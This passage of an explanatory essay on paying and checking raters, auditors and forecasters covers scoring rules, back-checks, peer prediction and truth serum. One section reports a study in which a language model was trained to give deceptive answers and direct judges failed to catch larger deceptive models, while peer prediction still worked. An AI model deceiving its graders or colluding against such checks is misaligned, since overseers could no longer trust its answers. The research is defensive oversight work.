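A much cheaper approach is to let clients choose and pay their providers, but tell the people who rely on their reports about the conflict of interest. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants guessed the value of coins in jars that they saw briefly and from a distance, with help from advisers who had a better view. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high.

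Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when their conflict was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. The people guessing discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their guesses averaged about $18, compared with $17 when they did not know, and they earned less money. Disclosure may have made advisers feel free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning. They may also have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected.

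Students guessing about coins differ greatly from professional raters with reputations to protect, and later experiments have found conditions in which disclosure helps. *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* (Church and Kuang, 2009) found that disclosure reduced bias when the people receiving the advice could also punish the adviser. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Many turned it down if they would have to disclose it, and their advice became less biased. A rating agency that gets nearly all its revenue from the companies it rates cannot make that choice without changing its business model.

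## Paying for accuracy when the truth becomes known

A borrower eventually repays its debt or defaults, so a designer can make part of a rating agency's pay depend on how close its report came to what happened. This gives the agency a reason to resist a client who wants a better rating. But some payment formulas that look reasonable reward an agency for claiming more certainty than it has.

### Rewarding an honest probability

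Penalizing an agency by the size of its error can encourage it to exaggerate. Suppose the agency must state the probability that a borrower will repay, and it believes the probability is 70 percent. If it reports 70 percent, its error is 0.3 when the borrower repays and 0.7 when the borrower defaults, so its expected error is 0.42. If it reports 100 percent, its error is 0 when the borrower repays and 1 when the borrower defaults, so its expected error is only 0.30.

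Squaring the error removes this temptation. The result is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Write *p* for the agency's belief and *q* for its report. The penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the borrower repays and *q*² if it defaults, so the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The agency's report does not affect *p*(1 − *p*), and (*q* − *p*)² is smallest when *q* = *p*. The agency therefore expects the lowest penalty when it reports what it believes. The table shows this for a belief of 70 percent.

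| Reported chance of repayment | Expected penalty, plain error | Expected penalty, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A scoring rule is proper if no other report gives a better expected score than stating one's true belief. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) describes strictly proper rules, under which every other report gives a worse expected score. A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper, because an agency that earns the same whatever it reports gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth. The squared-error rule is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic rule, which scores a report by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

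All this assumes that the agency cares only about its average pay. A report of 50 percent costs it 0.25 whatever happens, while a report of 70 percent costs either 0.09 or 0.49. A forecaster who dislikes risk may therefore report a probability closer to 50 percent than the one they believe. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) adapts the rules to such forecasters. The problem is probably smaller for a large agency, because luck mostly averages out over thousands of reports.

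### When the client also rewards the report

A proper rule works if the provider's only interest in the report is its score. Now suppose the client rewards a higher report, perhaps with future business. Let this favour be worth *b* for each unit of *q*, and let the provider lose *k* times its squared error. The provider expects to make

*bq* − *k*[(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)].

Raising the report slightly brings in *b* per unit and costs 2*k*(*q* − *p*) per unit. These balance when

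*q* = *p* + *b*/(2*k*).

Suppose *b* is $10,000, so each extra percentage point is worth $100 to the provider. If *k* is $50,000, the provider overstates the probability by 10 percentage points, so it reports 80 percent when it believes 70. This earns it an extra $1,000 from the client and costs it $500 on average. If *k* is $500,000, it overstates the probability by 1 percentage point.

A proper scoring rule makes lying more expensive but doesn't remove an outside bribe, so the stakes on accuracy have to be large compared with what the client can offer. Even then, some shading remains, because the penalty depends on the square of the error and is tiny when the error is small. Overstating the chance of repayment by one percentage point hardly matters for a borrower whose true chance is 70 percent. But if the true chance is 99 percent, the same overstatement makes the loan look riskless.

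Clients often want to clear a particular bar, such as investment grade, which makes the problem worse. Suppose the client pays the provider $10,000 for any report above the bar and nothing for a report below it. The provider will lie whenever that costs it less than $10,000. With *k* at $500,000, it will lie if its belief is up to about 14 percentage points below the bar. The false readings that clustered just under Gujarat's pollution limits fit this pattern, since a provider that only needs to clear a bar has no reason to go far past it.

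Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, proposes adjusting a forecaster's pay to offset his stake in the decision. In the paper's example, a mayor must decide whether to hold a ceremony in the town park or in a private banquet hall, and asks the local weather forecaster, who is related to the hall's owner, for the chance of rain. If the mayor knows how much the forecaster gains if she chooses the hall, she can deduct that amount from his pay when she does, so that his total gain depends only on his accuracy.

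In the earlier example, the designer would deduct $10,000 times *q* from the provider's pay. To do this, the designer must know what the favour is worth. If the designer guesses $8,000, the remaining $2,000 still shifts the report by 0.02 when *k* is $50,000. Boutilier shows that a designer who knows the favour's value only roughly can't guarantee honesty but can limit how far the provider shades the report. Making the penalty for error steepest near the bar helps, because a lie there would change the decision. For a credit rating agency, though, the favour is mainly future deals, and outsiders can only guess at their value.

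No scoring rule can correct a bias the provider doesn't notice, because the rule rewards the provider for reporting what it believes, and that belief is already slanted. In the company valuation experiment, the advisers' estimates stayed millions of dollars apart even when the advisers could win a bonus for accuracy.

### Paying for effort as well as honesty

Even an honest agency may put in too little effort, as in Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model. *Incentive provision in the credit rating industry* also assumes that agencies never lie, because regulators could repeat their calculations and punish them. These agencies earn money only when investors buy, so they have more reason to catch an overestimate of risk, which would lose them a sale, than to catch an underestimate.

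A provider will investigate only if it expects a better score to earn it more than the investigation costs. Suppose half of all borrowers repay. An agency that does no work can honestly report 50 percent and expect a squared-error penalty of 0.25. If a $20,000 investigation would move its estimate to either 90 or 10 percent, its expected penalty would fall to 0.09. That improvement of 0.16 is worth $8,000 when *k* is $50,000 and $80,000 when *k* is $500,000. The agency has a reason to investigate only if *k* is above $125,000, because only then is the improvement worth more than $20,000.

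The reward also has to rise with precision, or the agency will stop investigating early. In this example, a cheap investigation that moved the belief only to 70 or 30 percent would improve the expected score by 0.04, a quarter of the improvement from the expensive one. To get the expensive investigation, a designer has to pay the agency more for the extra 0.12 than the extra work costs it, and a flat fee pays nothing for that improvement.

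If the designer's budget is limited, a cruder rule can produce more effort. Suppose the agency can earn at most $100,000. A squared-error rule that pays $100,000 for a perfect report and nothing for a completely wrong one makes investigating worth $16,000 to the agency. The designer could instead ask only whether the borrower will repay, and pay $100,000 for the right answer. Because investigating raises the agency's chance of being right from 50 to 90 percent, it is now worth $40,000.

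Economists call this rule V-shaped because the agency's expected pay is lowest if it has learned nothing and rises in a straight line as its belief moves in either direction. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) finds that such a rule is best for a single question when the provider's only choice is whether to investigate. But the rule gives the agency no reason to tell the relying party whether it is 60 or 90 percent sure.

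The best rule also depends on how the provider learns. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021) considers designers who don't know exactly what each provider could find out, such as a teacher who wants all her students to grade one another's work carefully. It finds that the squared-error and logarithmic rules are each best in some of these settings. *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* (2023) studies investigations that take time. A provider that has searched for a while without finding anything may decide that further work isn't worth it. In some cases the designer can keep the provider working by moving the lowest point of the V away from its starting belief.

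These results come from models, and a designer will rarely know enough to choose the ideal rule. The size of the stakes probably matters more than the exact formula. (A prize for only the best forecaster is an exception, because it can reward exaggeration even if the underlying score is proper.)

### Why a clean record proves little

Scoring works well for weather forecasts, because forecasters find out every day whether it rained, but badly for ratings of the safest securities, which almost never default.

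Suppose 100 securities default independently of one another, and an agency says each has a 0.1 percent chance of default. If the agency is right, the chance of no defaults is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90. If the true risk of each is 1 percent, the chance of no defaults is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. An agency that understates the risk tenfold will therefore see no defaults more than a third of the time. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should, after seeing no defaults, still give the higher risk a 29 percent chance.

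The squared-error rule also hardly penalizes this mistake. Even with *k* at $500,000, an agency that believes the risk of default is 1 percent and reports 0.1 percent expects to lose only about $40. With the same multiplier, the logarithmic rule would raise the expected loss to about $7,000. But the agency would owe about $3.5 million whenever one of these securities defaulted, and even an agency that had honestly reported 1 percent would owe $2.3 million.

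Correlated failures make the record even less informative. If the 100 securities either all default or all survive, and the chance of default is 1 percent, the chance of a clean record rises from 37 to 99 percent, because the 100 ratings provide only one independent observation. More realistically, suppose a housing crash has a 5 percent chance of happening each year and causes a fifth of the securities to default, and that none default otherwise. The average risk is again 1 percent a year, but an agency that ignores the possibility of a crash has a 60 percent chance of getting through ten years without a default, even if it rates thousands of securities.

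*The Debasement of Ratings* (Calomiris, 2009) describes much the same mistake in the models for subprime mortgages. They relied on about ten years of house prices, which included only one recession, in 2001. Prices rose strongly during that recession, unlike in earlier ones. The models therefore fitted the recent record but gave little indication of what would happen if prices fell.

The crash can make careful agencies look bad too. An agency that correctly put the average risk at 1 percent would see 20 defaults out of 100 in the crash year. That would be practically impossible if defaults were independent, so a regulator who assumed they were independent would conclude that the agency had lied. To tell a careless agency from an unlucky one, the regulator needs results from several downturns, or from markets that don't all fall together.

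Lower grades are more useful for catching inflated ratings, because defaults are common enough to count. According to Calomiris, Moody's figures for December 2005, before CDO sales peaked in 2006, put the five-year chance of default at 20 percent for CDO layers rated Baa (its equivalent of BBB) and 2 percent for company bonds with the same grade. A designer should therefore score all of an agency's grades together, separately for each type of product, instead of waiting for AAA securities to fail. These scores don't fully test the top grade, since a model can be right about ordinary losses and wrong about a crash.

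### Deferred fees and clawbacks

An agency that receives its whole fee when a deal closes has no more money at stake in that deal. One remedy is to hold back part of the fee until the outcome is known. In a 2010 consultation on rating agencies, the European Commission described such a model, which it called "payment-upon-results". A large part of the fees would go into a fund, which agencies could borrow against to pay their running costs.

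Deferral increases what an agency can lose by being inaccurate, but only by the amount held back. If the agency charges $200,000 and the fund holds back half, *k* can't be more than $100,000 unless the agency also puts up its own money. In the earlier example, where the client's favour was worth $10,000 per unit of *q*, the agency would still overstate the probability by 0.05 even at that maximum.

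Delay also makes the money less valuable unless the fund pays interest. If an agency could earn 8 percent a year elsewhere, $100,000 paid in seven years is worth about $58,000 to it today. The agency could borrow against the fund to ease its shortage of cash, but much of its risk would pass to the lender if the lender could recover its money only from the fund. The employees who approved a rating may also have left before its accuracy is known, so the agency would need to defer some of their bonuses too.

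Under a clawback, an agency is paid first and has to return the money if its ratings prove wrong. Calomiris would first require each agency to state the probability of default and the expected loss in a default that each letter grade implies, because without numbers nobody can prove that a grade was wrong. If an agency's ratings of one type of product were too high for long enough, it would have to return fees it had earned on that product. Agencies would keep some of their fees in reserve to cover these repayments.

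Calomiris wants regulators to impose the penalty only when they are very confident that the error was intentional. This protects honest agencies from bad luck, but it also lets many careless ones escape. If the agency that put the risk of each security at 0.1 percent had rated 100 independent securities, three or more defaults would have less than one chance in 1,000 of occurring if its estimate were accurate. A regulator that required evidence this strong would catch the agency only 8 percent of the time if the true risk were 1 percent. A weaker standard of proof would catch more careless agencies, but would also punish more unlucky ones.

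A penalty that applies only to generous ratings gives agencies a reason to be too harsh. The squared-error rule avoids this by penalising mistakes in both directions. In 2009 the law professor John Patrick Hunt proposed another variant, in which an agency would give up its profits on a type of product if its ratings of that product proved poor, unless it had warned investors that the ratings were of low quality. This would give agencies a reason to admit when they don't understand a new product, though an agency could put the warning on everything.

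### Paying raters in the bonds they rate

A more direct way to give an agency a stake is to pay it in the securities it rates. Eckstein (2017), in *Skin in the Game for Credit Rating Agencies and Proxy Advisors*, explains a version that Yair Listokin and Benjamin Taibleson proposed. Suppose the agency's fee is $500, and each unit of the borrower's debt is worth $0.90 if it deserves a AAA and $0.80 if it deserves a BBB. The borrower pays the fee in debt, priced according to the agency's rating, so the agency gets about 556 units if it gives a AAA and 625 if it gives a BBB.

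If the agency rates BBB debt as AAA, it gets 556 units that are really worth $0.80 each, or about $444, so inflating the rating costs it $56. But if it rates AAA debt as BBB, it gets 625 units that are really worth $0.90 each, or $562.50. The scheme therefore rewards ratings that are too low, although the agency may still avoid giving them for fear of losing clients.

A borrower can also get round the scheme by secretly agreeing to pay 625 units for an inflated AAA rating, which restores the agency's fee to $500. If the borrower sells a million units, the higher rating brings in an extra $100,000, so it can easily afford this. Regulators would have to check the number of units in every deal to prevent it.

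Holding the debt also gives the agency a new conflict of interest, because it gains from keeping the rating high until it can sell. Investors with long positions put the same pressure on agencies. Listokin and Taibleson would address this by paying the agency its units of debt in instalments over the life of the debt. An inflated rating would raise the value of the units the agency already holds, but it would also reduce the number it gets in the next instalment. The agency would also have to keep its units and not hedge them by making a second investment that pays out if the debt loses value.

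Eckstein thinks the benefits would probably outweigh these problems for rating agencies, because investors can't easily see how hard an agency works but can eventually see which borrowers default. He also warns that investors might check less if they believed the agency had its own money at risk. For the highest-rated debt, that belief could be badly mistaken, because an agency holding AAA securities before 2007 would have collected interest for years without seeing any sign that its ratings were wrong.

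### Why these schemes remain rare

Some of the reasons against paying rating agencies by results are practical. Agencies need cash for salaries, and they prefer a certain fee now to an uncertain one in several years. The European Union's 2013 rules on rating agencies did not require payment by results.

A deeper reason is that the people who agree on the fee may not want accuracy. A borrower has no reason to offer an agency more money for a rating that might be lower. Investors could insist on accuracy, but many of them wanted generous ratings too. Calomiris adds that fund managers were risking other people's money and could blame the agencies for losses. A rating agency executive told him that after a bank dropped the agency for being too strict, the executive warned a large investor not to buy the deal, and the investor replied, "we have to put our money to work."

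Calomiris concludes that making investors pay for ratings would change nothing, and that regulators must make fees depend on accuracy. The claim that changing who pays would have no effect is probably too strong, since S&P's ratings rose when it began charging borrowers. But the need for regulators is hard to avoid wherever clients and investors both gain from generous ratings, because neither will offer a contract that penalises them.

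## Checking reports when the truth comes late or never

Nobody can score a report against an outcome that takes decades to arrive or never comes. A factory's smoke disperses soon after an auditor measures it, and no later event settles whether a student's essay deserved a B. A designer can still check such reports against an independent measurement of the truth or just a second opinion, but the less a check relies on measuring the truth, the easier it is to fool.

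### Random back-checks

A back-check repeats a provider's work on a random sample of its reports. Suppose a false report is worth *g* to the provider, a share *p* of reports are back-checked, and a provider caught lying pays a penalty *F*. If back-checks are always right, lying costs *pF* on average, so a provider that cares only about money will be honest when *pF* is greater than *g*.

If a provider gains $5,000 from a false report and 10 percent of reports are checked, the penalty has to be more than $50,000 to deter lying. Taking back the fee is rarely enough. If the fee were $10,000, losing it would deter lying only if the checkers repeated more than half of all the work. The main penalty therefore usually has to be the loss of future business, which does little to deter a provider that is about to leave the market.

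Back-checks can also be wrong. Suppose they catch 90 percent of the false reports they examine but also wrongly flag 5 percent of the honest ones. At a 10 percent check rate, lying raises the chance of a penalty from 0.5 percent to 9 percent. The penalty needed to deter lying is now about $58,800, and an honest provider expects to lose $294 per report to wrongful penalties.

| Quality of the back-check | Penalty needed at a 10% check rate | Expected cost to an honest provider, per report |
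|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | $50,000 | $0 |
| Catches 90% of false reports, flags 5% of honest ones | $58,800 | $294 |
| Catches 70% of false reports, flags 20% of honest ones | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| Catches 90% and flags 5%, with a second independent check before any penalty | $61,900 | $15 |

If the check catches a share *d* of false reports and flags a share *f* of honest ones, an honest provider loses *gf*/(*d* − *f*) on average. This loss doesn't depend on how often reports are checked, because checking twice as often halves the penalty needed but doubles the number of false accusations. More frequent checks do reduce the risk to honest providers, since each accusation costs them less. Unless fees rise to cover the loss, the careful providers may be the ones who leave.

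Protecting honest providers requires more accurate checks, and the cheapest way to get them is to repeat any check that finds a problem. If only 5 percent of reports are false, more than half of those flagged by the 90 percent check will be honest. After a second independent check, only about 6 percent of those still flagged will be honest. The designer can also base pay on a provider's average accuracy over many back-checks, as Gujarat did, so that a single mistaken check has little effect.

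### Test cases with known answers

When work is too expensive to repeat or depends on judgement, the designer can hide cases with known answers among the provider's ordinary work. Some forensic laboratories do this by sending their analysts mock evidence that looks like it came from a real investigation.

The tests have to look like real cases, because a provider that recognises a test will take special care over it. They should include both sound and unsound cases, or a provider could get a perfect score by failing every case.

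A few tests will catch only very poor work. A provider that misses 20 percent of problems has an 11 percent chance of finding every problem in ten test cases, and about a 1 percent chance in twenty. One that misses 5 percent still has a 36 percent chance of a perfect score on twenty. Hidden tests therefore suit providers that handle many similar cases, such as laboratories. They are much harder to use on a rating agency, because it would notice that no bank was behind a fake billion-dollar mortgage security.

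A corrupt provider may do well on hidden tests that a careless one would fail. If a client identifies its case to the provider, the provider can skew that report and treat all the others honestly, including the tests. Disguising clients' identities helps, where possible.

### Giving the same case to two providers

A designer who has no known answers to check reports against can give the same case to two providers without telling either about the other. Suppose each is right 90 percent of the time on a pass-or-fail question and their errors are independent. They disagree on 18 percent of cases. When they agree, they are wrong only 1.2 percent of the time, so agreement is good evidence that a report is right.

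Disagreement shows that one provider is wrong, but not which one. Penalising both would be unfair, since honest providers in this example disagree on almost a fifth of their cases. A third provider or an expert panel can settle individual disputes. Over many cases, the designer can also look for providers that often disagree with all the others. One that guesses at random will disagree with each of the others about half the time.

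### How peer prediction works

Peer prediction sets providers' pay by comparing two reports, without anyone deciding who was right. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) sets out the method for uses such as product reviews and grant applications.

The simplest scheme pays providers for agreeing with each other, but this can penalize honest reports. In an example adapted from the paper, half of all products are sound. A sound product makes a good impression on a provider 85 percent of the time, and an unsound one 45 percent of the time. A provider that gets a bad impression should conclude that the product is probably unsound, but there is still a 53.6 percent chance that the other provider got a good impression. If pay depends on agreement, the first provider has an incentive to report "pass" despite its bad impression.

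Peer prediction avoids this by rewarding each report for how well it predicts the other provider's report. The body running the scheme calculates that the second provider has a 71.2 percent chance of forming a good impression if the first has a good one, and a 53.6 percent chance if the first has a bad one. It treats a report of "pass" as a forecast that the other provider has a 71.2 percent chance of reporting "pass", and a report of "fail" as a forecast that this chance is 53.6 percent. It then uses a proper scoring rule to score the forecast against the other provider's report.

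Suppose it uses the logarithmic rule and pays $1,000 plus $500 times the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other provider's actual report. The logarithm is negative, so the second term reduces the payment. Each provider then earns the following.

| | Other provider says pass | Other provider says fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Provider says pass** | $830 | $378 |
| **Provider says fail** | $688 | $616 |

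If the other provider is honest, a provider with a bad impression earns an average of 0.536 × $688 + 0.464 × $616, or about $655, by saying "fail". Saying "pass" earns it 0.536 × $830 + 0.464 × $378, or about $620. A provider with a good impression expects $700 from saying "pass" and $667 from saying "fail". Honesty pays better in both cases because the scoring rule is proper and an honest report makes the scheme's calculation match what the provider believes about the other's report.

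Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no provider can gain by changing its behaviour alone. But it is not the only one. If both providers always say "pass", each earns $830 every time, and one that switches to "fail" gets only $688. Honest providers earn $684 on average, and they also have to do the work. (Always saying "fail" is an equilibrium too, but it pays only $616.)

A client who rewards passes makes this worse. A provider with a bad impression earns only about $34 more by reporting it honestly than by lying. To outweigh a $5,000 favour from the client, the scheme would have to multiply its payments by about 145, and the gap between the best and worst payments for a single report would then be roughly $65,500. If both providers always said "pass", they would collect both the highest payment and the client's favour.

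Miller and colleagues suggest defences against collusion. Providers can fund one another's payments, so that they can't all gain by colluding. Whoever runs the scheme can also choose which reports to compare after they are in, and bring in an outside expert when the pattern looks suspicious. But even if the total payment is fixed, providers who always say "pass" still avoid the work and keep their clients happy.

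The scheme also depends on knowing how often sound and unsound products make a good impression. Past reports can provide an estimate, but only if they were honest. *Binary-Report Peer Prediction for Real-Valued Signal Spaces* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) points out that real evidence is seldom simply good or bad. Providers have to decide how much evidence justifies a "fail", and comparing their answers alone cannot show whether they have settled on the right threshold.

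### Do people report honestly under peer prediction?

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues report on an online experiment they ran with more than 3,000 people. Players were put in small groups, and each privately received one of two kinds of sweet from a house that the whole group shared and where one kind was more common. Each player then reported which kind they had. Under one set of payments, players earned an average of $0.91 if everyone was honest, and either $1.20 or $1.50 if everyone gave the same answer regardless of what they had received.

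Most players learned to give the same answer as one another when that paid better than honesty, although they could not talk to each other. The researchers then changed the payments so that unanimous answers paid badly. Players stopped giving unanimous answers but did not become honest. When pay did not depend on peer prediction, most players told the truth.

Players could coordinate fairly easily, since they saw a summary of the others' claims after each of 20 or 30 rounds. The instructions also made clear that lying was acceptable. But rating agencies and auditors also deal with the same competitors year after year, and they have more money at stake. Worryingly, the payments seem to have made people less honest.

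Students who grade one another's essays can agree on grades by judging only length or spelling, which takes almost no effort. A reward scheme based only on the grades can't distinguish this from careful reading. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that no such scheme can guarantee that honest, careful work will be the most rewarding way for everyone to behave, unless its designer knows in advance how the students' impressions are related.

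Its alternative is to have a trusted person, such as a teaching assistant, grade a random sample of the essays. Students who graded a sampled essay earn more if their grade matches the trusted one, and everyone else gets a fixed reward. Suppose careful work costs *c*, and that when there is a check, careful work earns *A* on average and superficial work earns *B*. The check rate must be at least *c*/(*A* − *B*) to make careful work worthwhile. For example, if careful work costs a provider $2,000 and matches the trusted report 90 percent of the time, superficial work matches it 60 percent of the time, and a match earns $40,000, the check rate must be at least one in six.

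The paper proves that using peer prediction for the unchecked reports increases the number of checks needed, at least for every suitable form of peer prediction its authors knew of. When the others are all judging by length, a student who reads carefully loses the reward for agreeing with them, so the checks have to make up for that loss too. With a fixed reward for unchecked reports, each student can ignore what the others do. A designer who can make some trusted checks should therefore probably use them alone.

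### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec (2004) introduced in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, tries to remove the pressure to agree with the majority. Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Its score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual frequency to the geometric mean of its predicted frequencies.

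Suppose 40 percent of a group of inspectors say a bridge is unsafe, but the group predicted that 25 percent would. The minority answer, "unsafe", scores higher because it was more common than the group predicted. It scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, while "safe" scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22.

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An inspector who believes the bridge is unsafe will expect more colleagues to agree than an inspector who believes it is safe. Each inspector should therefore expect the group to underestimate how common their own opinion is, and so does best by answering honestly.

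Weaver and Prelec (2013) tested this in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*. In one experiment, 133 people said which of 72 names and terms they recognised. A third of the items were fake. People whose chance of winning $25 depended on their truth-serum score claimed to recognise fewer fakes than people entered in a lottery for the same prize, and about as many real items. This held even when the researchers offered everyone 10 cents for each item they claimed to know.

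The experimenters had told participants that the scoring rewarded honesty, so some may simply have believed them. But in another version, people who got the payments without an explanation also claimed fewer fakes as the survey went on.

Ten cents an item is a weak temptation compared with what a rating agency's clients can offer. One of the method's assumptions, listed in Prelec's (2019) slides on truth-serum mechanisms for survey research, is that respondents care only about their score. The theory also requires enough respondents that no single answer changes the totals. That suits a survey of hundreds of experts but not a market with three large agencies.

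### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring applies a similar idea to forecasts. The organiser splits forecasters with good records into two teams and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median (its middle forecast). If forecasters expect the other team to work hard and report honestly, their best guess about the truth is also their best guess about that median.

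Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested this on questions whose answers would arrive within a month, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They randomly divided 1,284 people into three groups. In one group, the five most accurate forecasters won $100 each. In another, $100 each went to the five whose forecasts most closely matched those of a panel of superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier tournaments. In the third group, the winners were chosen at random.

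Typical forecasts in the two scored groups were about equally accurate, and both groups' were more accurate than the lottery group's. On a fuller measure that also covered how uncertain people were, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group scored on accuracy. The result is encouraging, but it partly reflects the choice of panel, because the superforecasters whom people were trying to match were themselves offered prizes for accuracy.

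In a second study, in August 2020, two teams, each with about a dozen forecasters, predicted how 13 policies would affect US deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But their forecasts of deaths without any new policy were too low for both 2020 and 2021. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and almost 379,000 people died. The median for 2021 was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

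The teams may still have ranked the policies correctly, but their agreement is weak evidence that they did. Reciprocal scoring can also discourage forecasters from using information that only they have. A forecaster who has read an important article in a language none of the others speak earns more by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams, because someone on the other team will probably have read the article too. In a survey after the study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who responded said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief.

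### Peer prediction for AI models

Researchers have begun to use peer prediction to assess AI models that may be too capable for anyone to grade reliably. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) describes a method in which several models answer the same question. A separate model, which can be much weaker, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after seeing another's. An answer scores well if it helps the separate model predict the other answers.

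In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour) to give deceptive answers, then retrained it towards answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the model producing the scores was about sixty times smaller. Asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly worked less well.

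They also tested whether the scores could identify models that had been told to deceive. Direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, but peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was more than 100 times the judge's size.

The researchers used the questions' known answers only to measure accuracy. That makes this a better test than most, but judging whether a new model is dangerous is a very different task. The main theoretical results cover the case where one model deceives and the others stay honest, and Qiu and colleagues say that collusion needs more research. Their remedy for models that start with different beliefs is a large and varied pool, which helps only if the models don't all share the same mistake.

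### When providers share a mistake

Shared mistakes are a problem for every method that compares providers with one another. In the earlier example, two providers were each right 90 percent of the time. If half of each one's errors came from a shared blind spot, they would agree on 91 percent of cases instead of 82 percent, so they would look more reliable. But when they agreed, they would be wrong 5.8 percent of the time instead of 1.2 percent.

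Peer prediction even pays a provider less for reporting accurately when it notices a mistake that its peers have missed. Suppose one rating agency in 2006 had realised that its rivals' models ignored the risk of a nationwide fall in house prices. Under the payments in the earlier example, it would have earned $688 for failing a mortgage security that it knew the others would pass, but $830 for passing it. The Bayesian truth serum can reward a minority answer, but only if more people give that answer than people expected.

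This can happen without collusion, because providers may have learned the same methods, relied on the same data or worked for the same kind of client. In the valuation experiment, two sellers' advisers would have confirmed each other's overestimate, but a seller's adviser and a buyer's adviser would probably have disagreed by millions. A designer who duplicates work should choose providers with different funders, methods and training. This may be difficult in AI evaluation, where many evaluators have similar backgrounds.

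Variety reduces shared mistakes but can't rule them out, so some reports still need a check against the truth. If the full answer won't arrive for decades, a designer can ask related questions that resolve sooner. The COVID-19 forecasters' agreement about policies looked less reassuring once the death figures came in.

### Choosing a check, and checking the checkers

| Kind of report | Check that suits it | Main weakness |
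|---|---|---|
| A measurement that someone can soon repeat, such as a pollution reading | Random back-checks, with a second check before any penalty | Conditions may change between visits |
| Many similar cases, such as forensic samples | Hidden test cases | Providers may recognise the tests, or shade only for clients they know |
| A few large, complicated cases, such as ratings of mortgage securities | Two providers with different backgrounds, and an expert panel to settle disputes | Expensive, and both may make the same mistake |
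| Many small judgements, such as grades for essays | Trusted checks on a random sample, with fixed pay for the rest | Needs trusted checkers |
| Opinions from a large group | Bayesian truth serum | Fails if outsiders reward particular answers |
| Forecasts that resolve in decades | Reciprocal scoring, plus related questions that resolve soon | Rewards consensus, and the early questions may test different skills |

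A checker can be careless or corrupt too. It should not know what the provider reported, because it could otherwise copy the answer without doing the work. Its pay and future work should not depend on the provider, the client or how many faults it finds.

Someone should also check a sample of the checker's work. If providers file 1,000 reports, a checker might repeat 100 of them and a more trusted body might repeat 10 of those. As before, if a checker could earn $5,000 by covering up a false report, and one in ten of its checks is repeated, it must stand to lose more than $50,000 if caught.

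*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a body that would decide which organisations are qualified to verify AI systems and check that they stay qualified. It could be part of a regulator or stand alone. But a qualified organisation can still write a bad report, so such a body would also need to test the organisations' work.

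Each layer of checking is smaller than the one below, so the top layer can be slow and thorough. It should be accountable to the people a wrong report would harm, and it should not depend on business from anyone it checks.

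## Using reputation, liability and regulation

Rating agencies often argue that nobody needs to force them to be accurate, because an agency that loses investors' trust also loses its business. A simple inequality shows when this is true. Suppose a false report earns a provider *g* today. With probability *p*, the people relying on the report find out after *t* years, and the provider then loses future business worth *V*. If the provider discounts future money at a rate of *r* a year, it does better by staying honest as long as

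*pV*/(1 + *r*)ᵗ > *g*.

Suppose a provider expects to make $2 million a year indefinitely, which is worth $25 million at a discount rate of 8 percent. A client offers it extra work worth $1.5 million in return for one false report. In ordinary times, there is a 10 percent chance that investors discover the lie a year later and the provider loses everything. The expected cost of lying is then about $2.3 million, so the provider should refuse.

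| Situation | Chance of exposure | Years until exposure | Business lost | Expected cost of lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 10% | 1 | $25 million | $2.31 million |
| A boom, when few borrowers default | 5% | 1 | $25 million | $1.16 million |
| Late exposure | 10% | 8 | $25 million | $1.35 million |
| A captive market, where most clients have to stay | 10% | 1 | $5 million | $0.46 million |

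Any one of the three changes makes lying worthwhile, and mortgage CDOs before 2008 combined all three. A boom can also raise *g*, because there are more deals to win. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro add in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle* that competition for analysts varies with the economy, which also affects what a reputation is worth to an agency.

The captive market is the hardest of these problems to fix. *Credit Rating Agencies* (Bradshaw, 2021) cites Partnoy's argument that companies will keep paying for ratings, however poor, because legal rules effectively require ratings. Moody's recovery after the crisis supports this argument. Its public failure in 2007 and 2008 was unusually severe, but by 2011 its revenue was back above its 2007 level.

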